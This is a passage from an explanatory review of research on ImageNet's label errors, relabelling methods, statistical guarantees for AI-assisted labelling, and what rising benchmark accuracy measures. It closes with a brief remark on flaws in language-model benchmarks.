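Volkov and colleagues tried to get better labels from seven annotators whom they trained themselves. The annotators worked through groups of related classes, saw suggestions from models and revised class definitions as they went. Volkov and colleagues found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those of the 3.8% of images that contain no object from any ImageNet class. They also found that 33.3% of images have several valid labels. This figure is not directly comparable with the 21.6% reported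 by Tsipras and colleagues, because Volkov and colleagues counted a woollen cardigan as both "cardigan" and "wool", and their annotators had at first looked for every object, however small.

The new labels also cast doubt on some of the corrections from 2020. For 1,327 images, Tsipras and colleagues' crowd annotators had chosen a single label that differed from ImageNet's. GPT-5.4's answer matched their label for only 29% of these images, but it was valid under Volkov and colleagues' labels for 58%. Part of this gap arises because Volkov and colleagues allowed several labels per image and their annotators had seen suggestions from similar models. The gap still suggests that many of the 2020 corrections were wrong or incomplete.

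### Relabelling the training set

The training set is too large for this kind of manual work, so Chen, Harun and Kanan (2026) relabelled it automatically in *Unlocking ImageNet's Multi-Object Nature*. Their software first divides each photograph into regions that probably contain an object, without using labels. It then selects the regions that an existing classifier confidently matches to the original label, and trains a small classifier on those regions alone, because training on every region would teach it to call the background a whippet too. The new classifier then labels all the regions. It gave 20.5% of the images two or more labels.

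Chen and colleagues trained five models on the original labels and again on the new ones. The table gives the models' top-1 accuracy on the two ImageNet test sets. It also gives their mean average precision, after further training, on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with several labels per image. Mean average precision is higher when a model ranks images that contain an object above images that do not.

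| Model | ImageNet, old to new labels | ImageNet-v2 | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.2 to 78.7 | 66.1 to 67.4 | 77.0 to 78.9 |
| ResNet-101 | 79.3 to 80.2 | 68.2 to 69.2 | 79.5 to 80.2 |
| ViT-small | 81.4 to 82.0 | 70.7 to 72.2 | 79.1 to 83.3 |
| ViT-base | 83.7 to 83.4 | 73.6 to 73.9 | 83.0 to 84.7 |
| ViT-large | 84.6 to 84.3 | 74.7 to 74.9 | 84.8 to 86.4 |

The two largest models lost 0.3 points on ImageNet's original labels while improving on COCO, so a researcher who looked only at ImageNet accuracy would have rejected the better training labels. The extra labels may not account for all of the gains. An older method called ReLabel gives each crop of a training photograph a graded label from a strong classifier, and a ResNet-50 trained that way reached 67.3% on ImageNet-v2, almost the same as with the new labels. The new labels had a clearer advantage when any valid label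 counted, at 81.0% against 79.4%. They also share some of ImageNet's faults, because the classifier that produced them learned from the original labels and gives each region only one label. Chen and colleagues list 26 pairs of classes, including laptop and notebook, for which a single label per region does not work.

### Ilyas's later work on labelling

Automatic labels are cheap but normally come with no guarantee of quality. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) proposes a way to combine them with expert labels so that the total error stays below a chosen limit. An AI model labels every item and gives each label an uncertainty score. The procedure keeps the AI labels with scores below a threshold and sends the other items to experts.

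The difficulty is choosing the threshold without knowing which AI labels are wrong. Write *Y_i* for the expert label of item *i*, *Ŷ_i* for the AI label and *U_i* for its uncertainty. If the AI labels every item with a score up to *u*, the share of all *n* items that it gets wrong is

$$L(u) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{Y_i \neq \hat{Y}_i\}\,\mathbf{1}\{U_i \leq u\}$$

Experts label a random sample, which gives an upper confidence bound on *L*(*u*) for each possible threshold. The procedure sets the threshold at the lowest score where this bound exceeds the error limit *ε*. The share of wrong labels in the finished dataset is then at most *ε*, with a probability of at least 1 − *α*. For 10,000 photographs with *ε* and *α* both at 5%, this means at most 500 errors in at least 95% of runs.

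The proof starts with *u*\*, the lowest score at which the true error *L*(*u*) exceeds the limit *ε*. The procedure can break the limit only if it sets its threshold above *u*\*. This requires the bound at *u*\* to be no higher than *ε* even though the true error there is higher, and a valid bound fails in this way with a probability of at most *α*. Because *L*(*u*) never falls as *u* rises, only the bound at *u*\* matters, so the researchers don't need to correct for testing thousands of thresholds. The guarantee also requires no assumptions about the AI model. If the model's uncertainty scores are poor, experts have to label more items.

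Candès and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet with a ResNet-152, which gets 21.7% of the labels wrong on its own. With a 5% error limit, the method saved about 60% of the expert labels, and the error was at most 4.7% in 95% of the runs. A simple rule that accepts every AI label with an uncertainty below 10% did slightly better here, with the same saving and an error of 3.2%. But when GPT-4o labelled headlines about global warming, the simple rule had an error of 10.1%, while the method stayed under the limit and saved 28% of the expert labels.

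The guarantee covers agreement with the expert labels, and the ImageNet test used the existing ImageNet labels as the expert labels. A final label can be invalid only if it differs from the expert label or the expert label is invalid, so the total error rate is at most the sum of those two rates. If 12% of the expert labels were invalid, as Volkov and colleagues estimate for the validation set, a 5% limit on disagreement would guarantee only a total error rate below about 17%.

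## What rising ImageNet accuracy measures

If some of ImageNet's labels are wrong or arbitrary, a model can gain accuracy without getting better at recognising objects. Tsipras and colleagues therefore asked annotators to directly judge the predictions of 28 models, from AlexNet to EfficientNet-B7.

Annotators assessed the models' predictions in two tasks. The CONTAINS task measured the share of annotators who agreed that the predicted object was in the photograph, and the CLASSIFY task measured how often the prediction matched the annotators' choice of main object. More accurate models did better on both tasks, by more than we would expect from their higher rate of matching the ImageNet labels alone. Their mistakes were also more plausible. Annotators accepted the best models' predictions almost as often as they accepted the ImageNet labels, even though the two still differed on more than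 15% of images.

If the annotators were good judges, this means that models had improved at the real task and that many of their remaining "errors" were reasonable answers. But the annotators were not experts. They might, for example, be unable to tell two breeds of terrier apart and tick both labels for every photograph of either. A model that learned to separate the breeds would then gain accuracy, but its ratings would stay the same. The same would happen to a model that learned some accidental difference between ImageNet's "laptop" and "notebook" photographs, such as the usual background. The ratings would not show that only the first model had become better at recognising objects.

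Tsipras and colleagues accept both interpretations. The annotators' choice of main object matched the ImageNet label on only about 80% of images, even though the label was always on their short list. They also confused similar classes, especially dog breeds, more often than a ResNet-50 did. The annotators' ratings are good evidence of progress up to roughly the level of an untrained person, but weak evidence of progress beyond it.

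### Adaptive overfitting after the correction

Adaptive overfitting could also raise accuracy without any real improvement. Recht and colleagues had argued against this explanation because the slope between accuracy on the old and new test sets was above 1. Engstrom and colleagues found a slope of 1.13 ± 0.05 for the models they tested, but it fell to 1.01 ± 0.09 after they corrected for selection frequency.

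The correction matters because harder images raise the slope and overfitting that grows with accuracy lowers it, so a slope well above 1 could have hidden some overfitting. The corrected range is 0.92 to 1.10. At the low end, a model ten points ahead on ImageNet would be 9.2 points ahead on comparable new images, as if tuning to the test set had produced 8% of its lead. At the high end, it would be 11 points ahead.

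None of this shows that overfitting occurred. If newer models had overfitted no more than older ones, we would expect a slope of 1, and the estimate is almost exactly 1. Recht and colleagues' experiment with held-out training images also remains valid, since it involved no matching. Engstrom and colleagues also cite Mania and colleagues (2019), who found that similarity between models reduces adaptive overfitting. If two models get nearly the same images right, luck can contribute little to the difference in their scores, so a developer who picks the better one overfits little. Still, the slope would not reveal tuning that added the same few points to every model's score, and such tuning could explain part of the 3.6-point gap that remained after the correction.

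### Trained people on both test sets

The main reply to the bias explanation came from *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020), which tested whether humans also find the new images harder. The research group included all four creators of ImageNet-v2.

To score everyone fairly, three of the researchers first reviewed the top guesses of 72 models on 40,683 images from the two test sets. They judged 182,597 distinct predictions and allowed each image several correct labels. After a six-month break, they and two colleagues trained themselves on ImageNet's classes, using original validation images but none from ImageNet-v2. They wrote a guide detailing 431 classes and consulted a dog-show judge. Each of the five then labelled 1,000 images from each test set in shuffled order, and could consult the guide and 100 training photographs per class. They spent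 a median of 26 seconds per image.

The table shows their multi-label accuracy and that of three models, in per cent. AdvProp is a large EfficientNet, and FixRes was trained on a billion Instagram images.

| Labeller | ImageNet | ImageNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Human A | 91.9 | 91.1 |
| Human B | 94.7 | 93.9 |
| Human C | 96.2 | 96.7 |
| Human D | 95.7 | 94.8 |
| Human E | 97.3 | 96.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 |
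| AdvProp | 93.6 | 88.3 |
| FixRes | 95.5 | 89.6 |

The humans' scores changed by less than a point, while the models lost between five and nine. With 1,000 images per set, the margin of error on each person's change is roughly two points, and having more people label the same images does not reduce it much. The humans' true accuracy could therefore have dropped by about two points, but it is very unlikely to have dropped as much as the models' did. The humans did not hold steady just because they were close to a perfect score, since human A was less accurate than AdvProp on the old images but more accurate on the new ones. Memory does not explain it either, because humans D and E had not seen the test images before and did about as well on both sets.

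This can be consistent with Engstrom and colleagues' finding that crowd workers selected the new images less often than the old ones. The new images can be harder to recognize at a glance without being harder for someone who knows the classes and takes time. A crowd worker scans a grid of 48 photographs, whereas Shankar and colleagues' labellers could study one photograph for as long as they liked, in some cases up to 40 minutes. A trained labeller may still get a half-hidden throne right when only six out of ten crowd workers notice it.

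The labellers' timings fit this explanation. They took a median of a minute or less on 756 of the old images but only 714 of the new ones, a difference that would arise by chance about 3% of the time. The models also lost less accuracy on the images people labelled quickly, with FixRes dropping by 3.9 points rather than 5.9 and AdvProp by 3.6 rather than 5.3. Images that take people longer therefore seem to explain some of the models' loss, but not most of it. Shankar and colleagues did not settle whether less trained people would be as consistent, and the crowd workers' votes are a reason to doubt it.

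*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 models under 213 conditions, with ImageNet-v2 as its main example. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the study, objected that Engstrom and colleagues had already explained almost all of the drop in accuracy on ImageNet-v2. Taori and colleagues replied that models should match the robustness of human labellers even if Engstrom and colleagues' bias explanation is right. The reviewer had not known of Shankar and colleagues' experiment and wrote that it changed their view of the gap.

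Taori and colleagues argue that a good model should cope with images that have lower selection frequencies. This is a good argument, but it does not refute the bias explanation, which concerns how the new test set came to contain such images. Engstrom and colleagues, who proposed that explanation, also call the difference in selection frequency a distribution shift worth studying. Their correction undermines the claim that models lose 11 to 14 points on images that are equally easy to recognise.

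Taori and colleagues found that most techniques meant to make models robust did not help with natural shifts in the test images once they accounted for accuracy on the original test set. Training on more varied data did help, but even FixRes, trained on about 1,000 times as much data as ImageNet provides, lost nearly six points of accuracy.

### The score, the ranking and the ability

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, compare benchmarks to intelligence tests. A score supports a conclusion only when combined with further assumptions, and stronger conclusions require more assumptions. If the test images are numerous, independent of the model and randomly drawn from one source, the score is enough to infer how the model will do on new images from that source. Extending the result to other image-classification problems, or to image classification in general,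 requires separate evidence.

People often conflate three distinct claims about ImageNet: that a model's score is accurate, that the benchmark ranks models correctly, and that models have become better at recognising objects in the world.

ImageNet accuracy can understate how often a model is right. When Shankar and colleagues counted every valid label as correct, accuracy rose by a median of 8.9 points across their 72 models. Even multi-label scores can be too low. In *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues had a panel of five researchers review all 676 apparent mistakes that ViT-3B, a model with 89.5% top-1 accuracy, made under Shankar and colleagues' labels. In 298 cases the prediction was correct, the image was unclear or the original label was at fault. The title refers to a photograph labelled "dough" in which the model had recognised unbaked bagels.

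The review raised ViT-3B's multi-label accuracy from 96.3% to 97.9%. However, the panel looked only at images where the model's answer had been scored as wrong. If a label was wrong and the model had learned to repeat the error, the panel never reviewed the image. Some of the answers still counted as correct may therefore be wrong.

The claim about the ranking has much better support. Shankar and colleagues found few changes in the order of their models between top-1, top-5 and multi-label accuracy. Salaudeen and Hardt tested the ranking on ImageNot, a dataset they built to be different from ImageNet. Its 1,000 classes do not appear in ImageNet, and software chose the images by comparing web captions with the class definitions, without human checks. The researchers trained nine model designs on it from scratch, fixing the amount of tuning in advance so that they could not keep adjusting until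 the expected order appeared. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the order was identical. The best design was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets.

Salaudeen and Hardt conclude that a benchmark may not need clean labels to measure progress. That is plausible for the large steps between the nine model designs they compared. But they trained each model on ImageNot's labels and tested it on labels of the same kind, so a design that picks up a dataset's quirks well would do well on both ImageNet and ImageNot. The experiment also doesn't test whether a particular model trained on ImageNet works elsewhere.

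Small differences in rank are less reliable. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) collected new labels for the validation set. Six models proposed candidate labels, and five raters per image judged up to eight of them at a time. The resulting set, ReaL, has 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. The table compares top-1 accuracy on the original labels with multi-label accuracy on ReaL, in per cent.

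| Model | Original labels | ReaL |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 82.9 |
| NASNet-large | 82.6 | 87.6 |
| BiT-L | 87.6 | 90.5 |
| Noisy Student | 88.4 | 90.6 |

Noisy Student's lead of 0.8 points over BiT-L almost disappears with the ReaL labels, and its lead over NASNet-large shrinks from 5.8 points to 3.0. More generally, an extra point on the original labels was associated with 0.86 extra points on ReaL among the less accurate half of the models, but only 0.51 among the more accurate half. If a photograph shows both a desk and a monitor and its ImageNet label is "monitor", a model that changes its answer from "desk" to "monitor" improves its score on the original labels but not on ReaL, which accepts both answers.

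Beyer and colleagues found direct evidence of such gains. Photographs labelled "desktop computer" usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A model that recognised everything and picked one valid label at random would match the ImageNet label about 30% of the time, whereas Noisy Student matched it 71%. Newer models therefore improved partly by learning which object the ImageNet label refers to.

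Part of the rise in ImageNet accuracy reflects fewer real mistakes. Beyer and colleagues also asked raters to examine the models' remaining errors, and the number of clear mistakes fell steadily as accuracy rose, on both sets of labels. Vasudevan and colleagues' panel judged 155 of ViT-3B's mistakes to be major, meaning obviously wrong to a person who knows the classes, compared with about 89 for Greedy Soups, a model with 1.4 points more top-1 accuracy. Greedy Soups made fewer mistakes of every severity, though the share that were major did not change significantly.

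In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, Peychev, Müller and colleagues extended this analysis to 962 models. Their software first sets aside valid answers, then confusions between similar classes, and then errors with some other recognisable cause, such as naming an object that often appears in similar scenes. It counts the remaining errors as severe. The share of severe errors fell sharply as top-1 accuracy rose. At equal accuracy, models trained on more data made fewer severe errors, a difference that accuracy does not capture.

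These results and the human ratings make a good case that object recognition really improved. By 2022 the best models had also overtaken the best of Shankar and colleagues' human labellers on the original images, where Greedy Soups scored 98.6% and the labeller 97.4%. On the roughly 590 images of objects, the human was still ahead by 99.0% to 98.8%, a difference of about one photograph.

Improvement on photographs like ImageNet's doesn't establish how much models have improved on other kinds. Salaudeen and Hardt cite ObjectNet, a test set that shows objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds, on which the accuracy of standard ImageNet models dropped by 40–45%. ImageNet scores predict models' rankings on a similar test much better than their accuracy on it. This is relevant to the concern about unpredictable models that Ilyas raises in his Future of Life Institute statement.

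Current tests of language models have similar faults. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, from Madry's group, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) revised questions from fifteen popular benchmarks to remove errors and ambiguities. Leading models still failed some elementary maths problems, and noise in the original benchmarks had obscured these failures. SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, scores models by running tests on the code they write. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that many of the tests it had audited rejected correct solutions. So a model can lose credit for correct code, much as an image model can for a valid answer that ImageNet's single label leaves out.
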